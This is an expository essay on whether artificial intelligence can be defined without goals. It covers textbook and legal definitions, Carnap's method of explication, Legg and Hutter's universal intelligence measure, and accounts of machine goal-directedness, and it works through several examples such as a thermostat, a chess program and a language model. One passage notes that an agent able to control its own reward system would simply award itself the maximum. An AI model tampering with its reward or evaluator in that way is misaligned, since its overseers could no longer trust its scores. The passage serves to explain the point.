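# Whether artificial intelligence can be defined without reference to goals or objectives

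## What a definition of AI is for, and whose goals it may mention

Artificial intelligence, or AI, is a field of research that got its name at a summer conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. The term also covers machines the field has produced, such as chess programs, translation software, chatbots and video recommendation systems. Researchers have never settled on one definition, but most definitions in textbooks and in law mention goals. On the usual textbook account, a machine is intelligent to the extent that it achieves its goals. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, covers systems that work "for explicit or implicit objectives", a phrase the European Commission tries to clarify in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Here, "goal" and "objective" both mean an outcome at which a system's behaviour aims.

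Critics of goal-based definitions object that nobody can say exactly when a machine has a goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but that could be its own goal or the goal of whoever set it. Some would instead define AI by something such as likeness to human beings, learning, prediction, or satisfying what people want. Judging these proposals requires first distinguishing the different things "AI" can mean and the different parties a goal can belong to.

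### A field, a system and a property

In its broadest sense, "AI" refers to a field of research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* presents the candidate definitions from the best-known textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, all of which have the form "AI is the field that aims at building" something. Researchers may try to match human beings or an ideal of rationality, and they may care about how a system thinks or only about how it acts. Russell and Norvig want systems that act rationally. This kind of definition already mentions goals, but they are the researchers' goals and don't imply that the systems have any, just as medicine's aim of health doesn't imply that a stethoscope has that aim.

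Lawmakers need to define something narrower that a company can sell and an inspector can examine. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, began work on a definition in 2018. Its experts decided from the outset to define "AI system" rather than "AI" because, as they explain in the OECD's *What is AI?*, a system is more tangible and easier to make policy about. The EU's wording follows the OECD's closely.

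A definition of AI can also define intelligence itself, a property that a machine can have more or less of. Russell has turned the question "What is AI?" into "What is intelligence?", presumably on the assumption that everybody knows what an artifact is. The computer scientist Pei Wang did the same in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which proposed that intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He thinks of it as a matter of degree. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complained that this defines the "I" and leaves out the "A". He prefers to define AI as "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that studies how much of cognition is computable. They disagree at least partly because Wang is defining a property and Rapaport is defining a discipline.

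The difference between AI as a property and AI as a system also matters in practice. Optical character recognition, the software that turns a scanned page into text, uses textbook AI methods, yet the OECD experts note that the general public no longer thinks of it as AI. They see a continuum between AI and other software, with no clear line dividing them. A continuum suits the property well but makes it hard to define the system for regulation, since a regulation either applies to a product or does not.

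### Kinds of definition, and four tests

A dictionary definition reports how people use a word, so any mismatch with usage counts against it. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning, so it can't be faulted in this way. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, and nobody can object that raimexes are really something else. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for an approach between these two, which replaces a vague notion with a more precise one that still serves the old notion's important purposes.

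The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives "planet" as an easy example of explication. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet orbits the sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Eight planets met this definition and Pluto did not. Carnap's own example was "fish", which once included whales in everyday speech. Biologists found a concept that excluded whales more useful.

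Carnap held that no explication is the correct one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains. One can only be more useful than another for a given purpose. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many such problems come from muddled wording and disappear when the wording is replaced. Strawson's objection has some force for AI, because someone who wonders whether a chatbot really is intelligent doesn't get an answer when a committee gives the word a new meaning.

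Most serious definitions of AI are explications, including several that read like dictionary entries. Wang does give a plain report of usage, in which AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal reviewer can use that to decide whether a submission belongs, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know what to build.

Carnap's four criteria for an explication are similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Wang applied these to intelligence, and Chen (2026) later used them in *On the universal definition of intelligence* to compare six rival definitions. A slightly different set is more useful for the dispute about goals. It makes circularity a separate test and uses simplicity only to break ties, which is roughly the rank Carnap gave it.

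The first test is that a definition should sort the clear cases correctly. Chen's example of a failure is to define intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but doesn't measure intelligence. Some legal definitions fail almost as badly. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, collected a hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. In a quarter of the jurisdictions, the wording would count a sundial as AI, and another third had no definition. The whale example shows that a definition may give up a clear case if the gain is large enough, but it can't do this often.

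A definition of AI should also not be circular. Wang warns against defining intelligence by "mind", "thinking" or "cognition" unless one defines those first, which is no easier. Chen makes the same complaint about a dictionary entry that relies on the ability to "understand". The US Department of Defense has called AI the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. This uses "intelligence" to define artificial intelligence, though it at least refers to humans, whom one can observe. Any definition of intelligence by goals would also be circular if the only way to explain what it is for a machine to have a goal were to say that it behaves intelligently.

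People must also be able to apply the definition. Two people given the same machine and a reasonable amount of time should reach the same verdict about it. Definitions that rely on words such as "complex" tend to fail this test, and so would any that depend on a machine's inner states when nobody knows how to inspect them.

Finally, a definition has to suit its purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a boundary commission wants precision, a court wants fairness, and a mathematician wants fruitful ideas. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a policy research institute, points out that AI researchers have little need for legal precision. Their vague definitions drew funding to a broad set of problems and held a research community together. The same vagueness in a statute leaves a company unsure whether the law applies to it. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett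 (2019) sets out requirements for legal definitions, finds that existing definitions of AI do not meet the most important of them, and concludes that regulations should not rely on the term "AI".

The four tests conflict, because an exact definition often departs from ordinary usage and one that follows ordinary usage stays vague. Wang concedes that each researcher weights the requirements subjectively, so two careful people can apply all four tests and still prefer different definitions.

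### Five awkward machines

Sundials and running times are easy. Five other cases put more strain on a definition, and each does so at a different point.

A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on when the room gets too cold. Describing it as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees is a rather good way to predict its behaviour. Hardly anyone calls it intelligent, so a definition that requires only the pursuit of a goal is too broad.

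Linear regression fits a straight line to data, such as the prices of flats against their floor area, by choosing the line with the smallest total squared error. It learns from data, in a sense, and minimises an explicit quantity, yet statisticians were doing it with pen and paper long before computers existed. The European Commission lists it among traditional optimisation methods and places systems that improve or speed up such methods outside the AI Act. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties interprets the exemption as covering only that use, with regression otherwise falling within the law.

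The chess program is a classical one that does no learning. It looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest reply. Its goal is as plain as any machine's. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual effort. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as Weitzel recounts, experts called it merely fast, and Kasparov compared its intelligence to an alarm clock's. Officials also disagree. Although the Commission and the OECD use nearly the same definition of AI, the Commission puts such a program under "classical heuristics", outside the legal definition, while the OECD's experts discuss Deep Blue as an AI system with a prodigious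 ability to reason.

A pretrained next-word predictor is a language model before anyone has trained it further into a chatbot. It assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. The OECD experts describe developers as giving such models the objective "predict the next word", and add that the engineers may not know what other objectives are implicit in the training data. Although the training had an objective, it is not obvious that the finished model has one, because it can continue a general's speech as easily as a pacifist's.

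The last machine is a recommender that has learned from data and has the explicit objective of maximising clicks. It may be extremely good at this, but its user may want to be well informed, or to go to bed. A definition that judges AI by how well it satisfies people's preferences may have to call the recommender poor AI, or not AI at all, which most people would find odd.

### Whose goals

One example covers the remaining terms. A kitchen robot fetches drinks for Ines, who likes tea better than juice and juice better than nothing. Each ranking of one option above another is a *preference*. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how good it is, such as 10 for tea, 6 for juice and 0 for nothing. A *reward function* gives a number to each step along the way, so it can also include penalties. Here it might give −1 for every minute Ines waits, plus 10 for tea or 6 for juice when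 the drink arrives.

Juice takes one minute. Tea takes three minutes if the kettle is still hot and six if it is cold. The totals are therefore 5 for juice, 7 for tea from a hot kettle and 4 for tea from a cold one. A *policy* is a rule that fixes an action for each situation. The best policy by these totals is to make tea when the kettle is hot and bring juice when it is cold.

Suppose the engineer had entered 9 for juice. The ranking is still right, with tea above juice and juice above nothing. But juice now comes to 8, more than tea can ever reach, so Ines never gets another cup of tea. If a magazine tested kitchen robots only on how many seconds they take to produce a drink, this robot would win.

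The kitchen example involves three different goals. The *machine's goal* is the one specified by the engineer's numbers, and the robot achieves it perfectly. The *evaluator's goal* is the one the magazine scores by, and the robot achieves that too. The *user's goal* is what Ines wants, and the robot fails to achieve it. Engineers and manufacturers also have goals, but these mostly matter through their effect on the other three, as when an engineer writes the machine's numbers, picks the test, or guesses what the user would like. The European Commission makes a related distinction between a system's objectives, which are internal to it, and the "intended purpose" for which a provider supplies it.

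An evaluator's goal need not exist inside the machine. In Russell's account of rationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a performance measure scores the sequence of environment states that an agent's behaviour produces. One could score a river the same way, by how fast it carries logs to the sea. A machine's behaviour also doesn't settle what is inside it. The engineer could have skipped the numbers and written the kettle rule directly, in two lines of code, and Ines would have noticed no difference. People disagree about whether a robot built that way would have a goal of its own.

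So the question whether one can define AI without reference to goals is really three questions:

1. Can anyone define AI without mentioning the machine's goals?
2. Can anyone define it without mentioning the user's goals?
3. Can anyone define it without mentioning any goal at all, the evaluator's included?

A definition of AI may leave out the machine's goals and still depend on people's. Newell once proposed treating intelligence as success on intelligence tests and other tests of mental ability. That definition attributes no goals to the machine, but someone had to decide which answers earn marks. A definition based on human preferences may also leave out the machine's goals, but it centres on the user's. The arguments against mentioning goals differ in scope. The objection that nobody can tell what a machine is trying to do raises a difficulty for definitions that mention the machine's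 goals, but not for a magazine that tests machines with a stopwatch.

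## Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

The best-known definitions of intelligence in AI count a machine as intelligent when it succeeds in reaching goals. They therefore seem to require a view about what the machine is trying to do, whereas a magazine can time kitchen robots without one. This idea of intelligence is far older than computers, and its most exact modern version is more like timing the robots than its wording suggests.

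### From Aristotle to the textbook

Aristotle held that people take an end for granted and deliberate only about the easiest and best way to reach it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces AI's notion of intelligence back to this idea. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people should maximise expected value, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the kitchen robot spills half the cups of tea it carries. If tea is worth 10 to Ines and a spilled cup is worth nothing, fetching tea has an expected value of 5, so the robot should bring juice, which is worth 6.

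In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing outcomes by their utility, meaning their worth to the person who gets them, rather than by money. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions that rational preferences must meet. One is that someone who prefers tea to juice and juice to water must also prefer tea to water. An observer can describe any agent that meets all the conditions as maximising the expected value of a utility function, whether or not the agent stores anything like a table of utilities internally.

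John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), written for lay readers. The words "computational part" distinguish thinking from strength, money and luck, which also help people achieve goals. In one branch of AI that McCarthy pioneered, programmers write a program's goals as sentences of mathematical logic, and the program infers which actions would achieve them, so anyone can read the goals in the program itself. McCarthy didn't consider his definition finished. He thought there was not yet a solid definition of intelligence that didn't relate it to human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

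Russell defines a machine as more intelligent the more its actions "can be expected to achieve its objectives". The word "expected" matters because the intelligent choice is the one most likely to work given what the player knows, even when it ends badly. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* with a game in which a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" If you answer yes, he gives you the note, and if you answer no, he keeps it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering yes every time, but on that round he shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might have said no and survived.

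### The standard model

Russell calls building machines on this formula the standard model, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". Two of its several forms cover a great deal of AI.

In least-cost search, designers give a program a set of possible actions, the cost of each, and a test for whether it has reached the goal. For example, a route planner might be able to reach a station by a bridge or a tunnel. The bridge is 4 minutes away and the station another 5 beyond it, while the tunnel is 6 minutes away and the station another 2 beyond it. A program that compared only the first steps would choose the bridge and take 9 minutes, but one that searches whole routes finds that the tunnel takes 8.

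In reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward function and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. The program learns a policy from experience. Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show why the program has to look ahead. In a version with simpler numbers, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 1 per turn, while climbing gives nothing but lets the program slide down on the next turn for a reward of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, two turns of rest are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while climbing and sliding are worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the best policy is to climb. With a discount factor of 0.3, the totals are 1.3 and 0.9, so the best policy is to rest. The best policy therefore depends on how much weight the designers give to future rewards, even when the slide and its rewards stay the same.

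People write the objective in both cases. Russell points out that this isn't unique to AI. He notes that control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise welfare. So the standard model by itself doesn't distinguish AI from statistics. Russell also now rejects it as a way to build machines, because people can rarely state their objectives completely.

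### Seventy-one definitions and one sentence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine, and they began by collecting existing ones. Their *Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) contains 71, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it involves the agent's ability to succeed by the standard of some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

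The collection supports the middle feature less directly than the other two. Ten of the 18 definitions by AI researchers mention a goal or an end, including Legg and Hutter's own. Only four or five of the 35 by psychologists do, depending on whether acting "purposefully" counts, and none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups do. These mostly concern learning, reasoning, solving problems and adapting. The idea is well established among computer scientists, though. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) finds goal achievement at the core of definitions by James Albus, Ben Goertzel, Ray Kurzweil, and Legg and Hutter.

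Legg and Hutter infer that other definitions of intelligence also involve goals. Several psychologists write of success, or of the capacity "to profit by experience", and nobody can succeed or profit except by the standard of some objective. That seems right, but it leaves open whose objective it is. A pupil who profits by experience may do so by the teacher's standard. Legg and Hutter treat reasoning and planning as causes of intelligence. In their view, an agent's intelligence is the effect of its capacities, whatever they are, on what it can achieve. They object that defining intelligence as abstract thinking leaves "abstract thinking" undefined, and that defining it by knowledge raises the question of whether a library is intelligent.

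### The measure

They then turned the sentence into mathematics, first in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and at greater length a year later. The intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives, for every possible history of events so far, the probability of each next action.
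- μ is an environment, which could be a game, a puzzle or a whole world. It is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and the next reward, given the history.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
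- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string has a high one.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, a capital upsilon, is the weighted total over all environments.

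A coin game shows how V works. In each round, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two fair coins. The prize for a correct guess is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on, which keeps the total within 1. Exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses one can expect a total of 0.5. A player who picks none, one or two at random is right a third of the time and can expect about 0.33.

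The environments are weighted because the set E is infinite, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

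Suppose there were only two environments, one of 1 bit with a weight of 0.5 and one of 3 bits with a weight of 0.125. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one, so its total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.475. Agent B scores 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.3625. A counts as more intelligent, although B has the higher unweighted average.

The lengths of the programs depend on the language they are written in, called the "reference machine". On a machine where the second environment has a 1-bit program and the first has a 3-bit program, A now totals 0.2125 and B totals 0.5125, so B wins. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change the order of agents, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple. Bennett (2025) makes a much stronger criticism in *What the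 F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, arguing that a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent optimal on the measure. An evaluator must at least choose a machine and defend the choice.

### Whose goal is in the formula

The formula does not require the agent to want anything. An agent is any function from histories to actions, and Legg and Hutter explicitly allow one that only prints the digits of the square root of *e*. The rule "always guess one" scores 0.5 in the coin game whether or not it wants the reward. Even an agent that acts at random has a score, though a very low one.

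In their prose, Legg and Hutter give every agent the same goal, to maximise reward. The environment, μ, determines what earns reward, and so whether the agent has to win at chess or keep a room warm. They concede that including reward in the environment is a convenience, since a universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. A more accurate picture would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a "separate goal system" that inspects the environment and hands out rewards. The agent can't control the goal system, because a perfect agent would then always award itself the maximum. Whoever writes the goal system is the evaluator. Bennett makes this point about ordinary engineering, where a developer who builds an AI for some purpose also decides whether it has served that purpose, and is part of the AI's environment.

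The most famous goal-based definition does not require the machine to have a goal of its own, but it does require an evaluator to have one, because V is a sum of rewards.

To score well across unfamiliar environments, an agent has to notice what brings reward and do more of it. An agent that ignored reward would mostly score badly, however well it understood its surroundings, just as a rat that isn't hungry may not bother to finish a maze. Machines near the top of the scale will therefore tend to behave as if reward were their goal, even though the definition doesn't require them to have one. Whether behaving that way amounts to having a goal is a separate question.

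### Why the definition won

Some early AI researchers aimed to copy human thought, but Russell reports that rationality prevailed as the definition of intelligence. One reason is that outsiders can measure performance. *What is Intelligence?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that people usually care about performance, such as whether a machine can do a worker's job, rather than whether it has a particular internal feature. Because the definition depends on performance, it still applies when the technology changes. Someone who defined intelligence by logical inference in 1970 would have needed a new definition when neural networks became dominant.

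The definition also covers animals and machines. Albus wanted a scale that ran from an insect to Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could ever build. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) argues that Legg and Hutter's definition "measures what matters for control", because when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one typically gets its way.

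Υ can only be approximated, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a large sample of environments and using a cruder measure of complexity. In practice, researchers use hand-built benchmarks. One popular measure, the time horizon, rates an AI system by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that it tracks agency by performance on benchmark tasks "without saying what a goal or a belief is". This measure also relies entirely on the evaluator's goals.

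Υ is now used mainly as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses it to explain what it would mean for machines to far surpass human intelligence, but adds that this isn't meant literally. The report also considers the objection that "all computable tasks" is too broad a class, and suggests that the class could be limited to tasks "of current and future human interest". That would make the score more relevant, but the definition would then depend on human interests, and one of its merits was that it made no reference to humans.

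### Intelligence without an objective

Legg and Hutter include goals in their definition of intelligence because the concrete kind of intelligence that interests them appears only when an agent has an objective to apply it to. They wrote in 2006 that an agent without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but that its intelligence "would have no observable consequences". In 2007 they added that it would have no practical consequences either.

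Intelligence seems to be observable in a machine that has no objective of its own, because a system can give answers without pursuing anything, and people can check the answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building such a system, which they call "Scientist AI". It would consist of a model that generates theories to explain data and a second component that answers questions by giving probabilities. They intend it to understand the world rather than act on it, and they describe ways of preventing it from developing goals. They may be wrong that a very capable system would stay free of goals. But if it were built and predicted experimental results better than any physicist, people could observe its intelligence from those predictions.

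A defender could answer that such a system does have an objective, which is accuracy. Engineers would train it with an objective, but that objective is theirs, and calling it the system's own assumes what the argument was meant to establish. Legg and Hutter's survey includes a simpler example, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which asks for the missing letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A program that can only complete sequences would show some ability on it. Legg and Hutter object that the test is passive, and that success in the real world takes more than being an insightful spectator. That may be true, but it is still possible to tell which spectators are more insightful.

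The argument is much stronger if "objective" can mean the evaluator's objective. The letter m counts as a success only because somebody has decided that the simplest continuation is correct. Without a standard, an observer could not judge the outputs to be good. This is a reason to keep a standard of success in the definition, but not to require the machine itself to have a goal.

### Money, computing power and understanding

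A common objection is that the definition counts resources as intelligence. In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, the writer imagines being given ten billion dollars by Bill Gates. The money would let the writer achieve far more goals in far more environments, but presumably would not make the writer more intelligent. The suggested fix, which MIRI also favours, is to divide an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses.

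The gift of money is a problem for Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition but hardly for their formula, Υ. Υ tests every agent in the same set of environments, and a bank balance is part of the environment, not part of the agent's rule for choosing actions. McCarthy's restriction to the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals also excludes the money. But Υ does not penalize the use of computing power, so an agent that needs a warehouse of processors scores the same as one that makes identical choices on a phone.

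Legg and Hutter accept that their definition of intelligence does not account for limited resources. They argue that if such limits are unavoidable, the definition does not need to include them, and if they are not, it would be odd to deny that an extremely powerful machine was intelligent because it ran on a new kind of computer. They also ask the reader to imagine a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

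The rat is a counterexample to dividing by resources, which also favors very small machines. A gadget that scores 0.01 on one watt would beat a machine that scores 0.5 on a hundred watts, because it scores 0.01 per watt and the machine scores only 0.005. MIRI's post acknowledges that the idea is still vague and mentions a penalty for resource use as one way to make it precise, which might avoid the worst of these problems. It seems better to measure intelligence and efficiency separately, as Legg and Hutter do, although on their view a brute-force program loses no credit for the computation it uses. McCarthy, by contrast, thought that when a program needs vast amounts of computation to match people, its designers haven't understood the mechanisms that the task requires.

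Others object that performance can't show understanding. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care". If understanding improves an agent's performance in any environment, that improvement already raises Υ. If it makes no measurable difference, they don't see how anyone could define it.

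This reply is enough for an engineer who wants powerful machines, but not for someone who wants to know whether the table is really intelligent, a question Legg and Hutter set aside. Their reasoning also applies to goals, though they don't draw that conclusion. If two players make identical guesses in every coin game, one because it wants coins and the other because it follows a rule, they get identical scores. Anyone who leaves understanding out of the definition because it makes no measurable difference should leave out the machine's own goals for the same reason.

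### The five machines

Russell's formula implies that a good thermostat is very intelligent, because he counts thermostats as agents and a good one does almost exactly what its objective requires. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by measuring performance across "a wide range of environments". In one of their illustrations, the agent gets a reward of 1.0 when it feels warm, 0.3 when hot, and nothing when cold or roasting. A thermostat would do well there and badly nearly everywhere else, so its score would be tiny. The score would still be above zero, however, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to draw a line somewhere on the scale.

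Linear regression fits the standard model perfectly, since it chooses the line that minimises a loss. It has no score on Υ until somebody connects it to an environment, for example by treating its predictions as actions and rewarding accurate ones. It would then do well in environments where the relationships are linear. This is a narrow ability, but Υ gives such environments a lot of weight because linear regularities are simple.

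The three definitions differ most on chess programs. By Russell's formula, a chess program is highly intelligent because it can be expected to win. McCarthy called programs that perform impressively using only well-understood mechanisms "somewhat intelligent". Legg and Hutter score Deep Blue very low, below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked, picks the best of them nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. They argue that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. This verdict is sensible for general intelligence but a strange basis for defining AI, since chess programs are among the field's most famous products. Russell doubts that any single scale suits machines, because a machine can be very good at remembering and unable to plan, like a search engine,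 or the reverse, like a chess program.

Russell's formula is hard to apply to a next-word predictor because of the word "its". The model is very intelligent by this formula if predicting the next word is its own objective, but if that was only the objective of its training, the formula can't settle how intelligent it is. Υ does assign the model a score, but the score depends on what counts as the agent. A predictor alone outputs probabilities, and someone must add a procedure for turning them into actions. Genewein and colleagues describe planning and decision-making as a layer that engineers could add to a predictor to get a general agent. They also say that the ideal agent should be compared with the whole learning system, including the training algorithm, rather than with the finished model.

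The recommender is the easiest of the five cases. It pursues clicks and gets them, so it succeeds fully under both Russell's formula and Legg and Hutter's, though its Υ score is limited because it does well in only a narrow range of environments. A user's wish to have been asleep an hour ago doesn't affect either result unless the evaluator decides to reward sleep. This matches how most people would describe the recommender, as clever and bad for them.

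## What it takes for a machine to have a goal

Applying Russell's formula or McCarthy's definition to a machine requires knowing whether it has goals and what they are. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, began an essay on intelligence by asking what a goal is, how anyone can tell that something is trying to achieve one, and whether a thermostat is doing so.

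Some people judge whether a machine has a goal by whether it corrects its errors. Others ask whether supposing that it has a goal helps an observer understand it better, or whether something inside the machine represents a goal.

### Correcting errors

The first of these ideas came out of the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, where a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state of things and a goal state, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

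In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, even though its designer had one, because it does not move towards a final condition. They admitted that this definition was vague and used feedback to make it more precise, reserving the old word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by how far the object still is from its goal.

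A thermostat easily qualifies as having a goal, because the gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees controls the heating. It is less clear that the goal belongs to the thermostat alone. *Math for AI safety* describes a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still, even though nothing inside the thermostat has changed. The feedback was a property of the thermostat, the heater and the room together, and on this account the goal was too.

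The next-word predictor's training process has a goal by the test of negative feedback, but the finished model does not. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts the model to reduce the error, which is negative feedback. After training, nobody tells the model whether its words were right. It does read back the text it has produced so far, but nothing compares that text with a target.

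There are reasons to doubt that feedback is what gives a machine a goal. A statistician can calculate the best line through some data in one step, from a formula, or can have a program adjust a line repeatedly until the error stops shrinking. Both methods produce the same line, and it would be odd if only the second involved a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues faced a similar problem with a frog that strikes at a fly too fast for any signal from the fly to correct the strike. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet their classification includes purposeful behaviour without it, and they put the frog in that category. Most people would agree that the frog is trying to catch the fly. If so, feedback is one way of pursuing a goal, and having a goal must consist in something else.

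### Usefulness to an observer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that having a goal depends partly on the observer. An observer can explain a thing by its physical make-up, by its design, or by treating it as something that has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. Dennett calls the last approach the *intentional stance*. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes it as a level of explanation that people can use when a system is too complex for the other two. On this view, there is no further question about whether the system really has the goal or only seems to.

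Sutton adopted this idea for AI, defining a goal-seeking system as one that people can understand more usefully in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms. Matuschak applies the idea to a thermostat. It has a goal for a resident, who does best to think of it as keeping the room at a certain temperature, but not for a technician repairing it, who does best to think about how it works.

The text predictor is a harder case. Its mechanism consists of billions of numbers that hardly anyone can use to predict what it will write, which leaves predicting from the outcomes it seems to aim at, and it is unclear which outcomes those are. If the text opens with a general addressing his troops, a reader can guess the continuation fairly well by asking what a general would want to achieve. If it opens with a pacifist at a rally, the reader asks what the pacifist would want. The useful goal in each case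 is the speaker's, so it changes with the text. One could say instead that the model always aims to continue the text in the most likely way, but this only describes what the model does and doesn't identify anything it brings about by doing it.

One objection to Sutton's definition is that a machine could lose its goals because somebody learned more about it. Kasparov had to treat Deep Blue as trying to win, but someone with an exact copy of the program would not, since they could run it to find the next move. A defender of the definition has a good answer, which is that the copy's owner still needs the goal to predict that a beginner will lose without first running the program move by move.

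### A goal stored inside

On a third view, a machine has a goal if some internal state represents an outcome and helps to steer the machine towards it. McCarthy's logic programs plainly have goals in this sense. The kitchen robot with numbers for tea and juice would also have one, but the robot with only the kettle rule would not.

Whether the thermostat has a goal depends on what counts as representing one. The position of its dial stands for 20 degrees, and turning the dial changes what the thermostat does, which may be enough. The thermostat doesn't qualify if a machine must also use the representation to plan. The predictor contains no copy of its training objective, because the formula for the error is part of the training program. It may well contain states that stand for what the general or the pacifist wants, since these would help it predict their words. But representing those goals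 would not by itself mean that the predictor has them, just as a novelist can keep track of what a murderer wants without wanting it.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise two further problems. Different machines, or even a single machine, may store the same goal in different ways, which makes it hard to know what to look for. Part of a goal may also lie outside the machine. They imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, so nobody could discover from its brain alone that its goal was cheese.

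### How any behaviour can be optimal

Many researchers try to infer goals from behaviour because internal states are hard to read. One objection is that, by this method, every object would have a goal.

1. A machine's behaviour amounts to a policy that covers every situation it could meet.
2. A reward function may attach any number to any action in any situation.
3. One reward function therefore gives 1 whenever the machine does what its policy prescribes, and 0 for anything else.
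4. Over *n* steps the machine earns *n*, the highest possible total, and a machine that ever departs from the policy earns less.
5. The machine's behaviour is therefore optimal for that reward function.
6. If having a goal means no more than behaving optimally for some reward function, every machine has a goal.

A thermostat stuck on "off" reads 15 degrees, then 18, then 22, and sends "off" each time. Under a made-up reward function that gives one point for each "off", it earns 3 out of 3. A working thermostat set to 20 degrees would send "on", "on" and "off", and earn 1. The broken thermostat therefore achieves its "goal" perfectly, and by Russell's formula it would be as intelligent as a machine can be.

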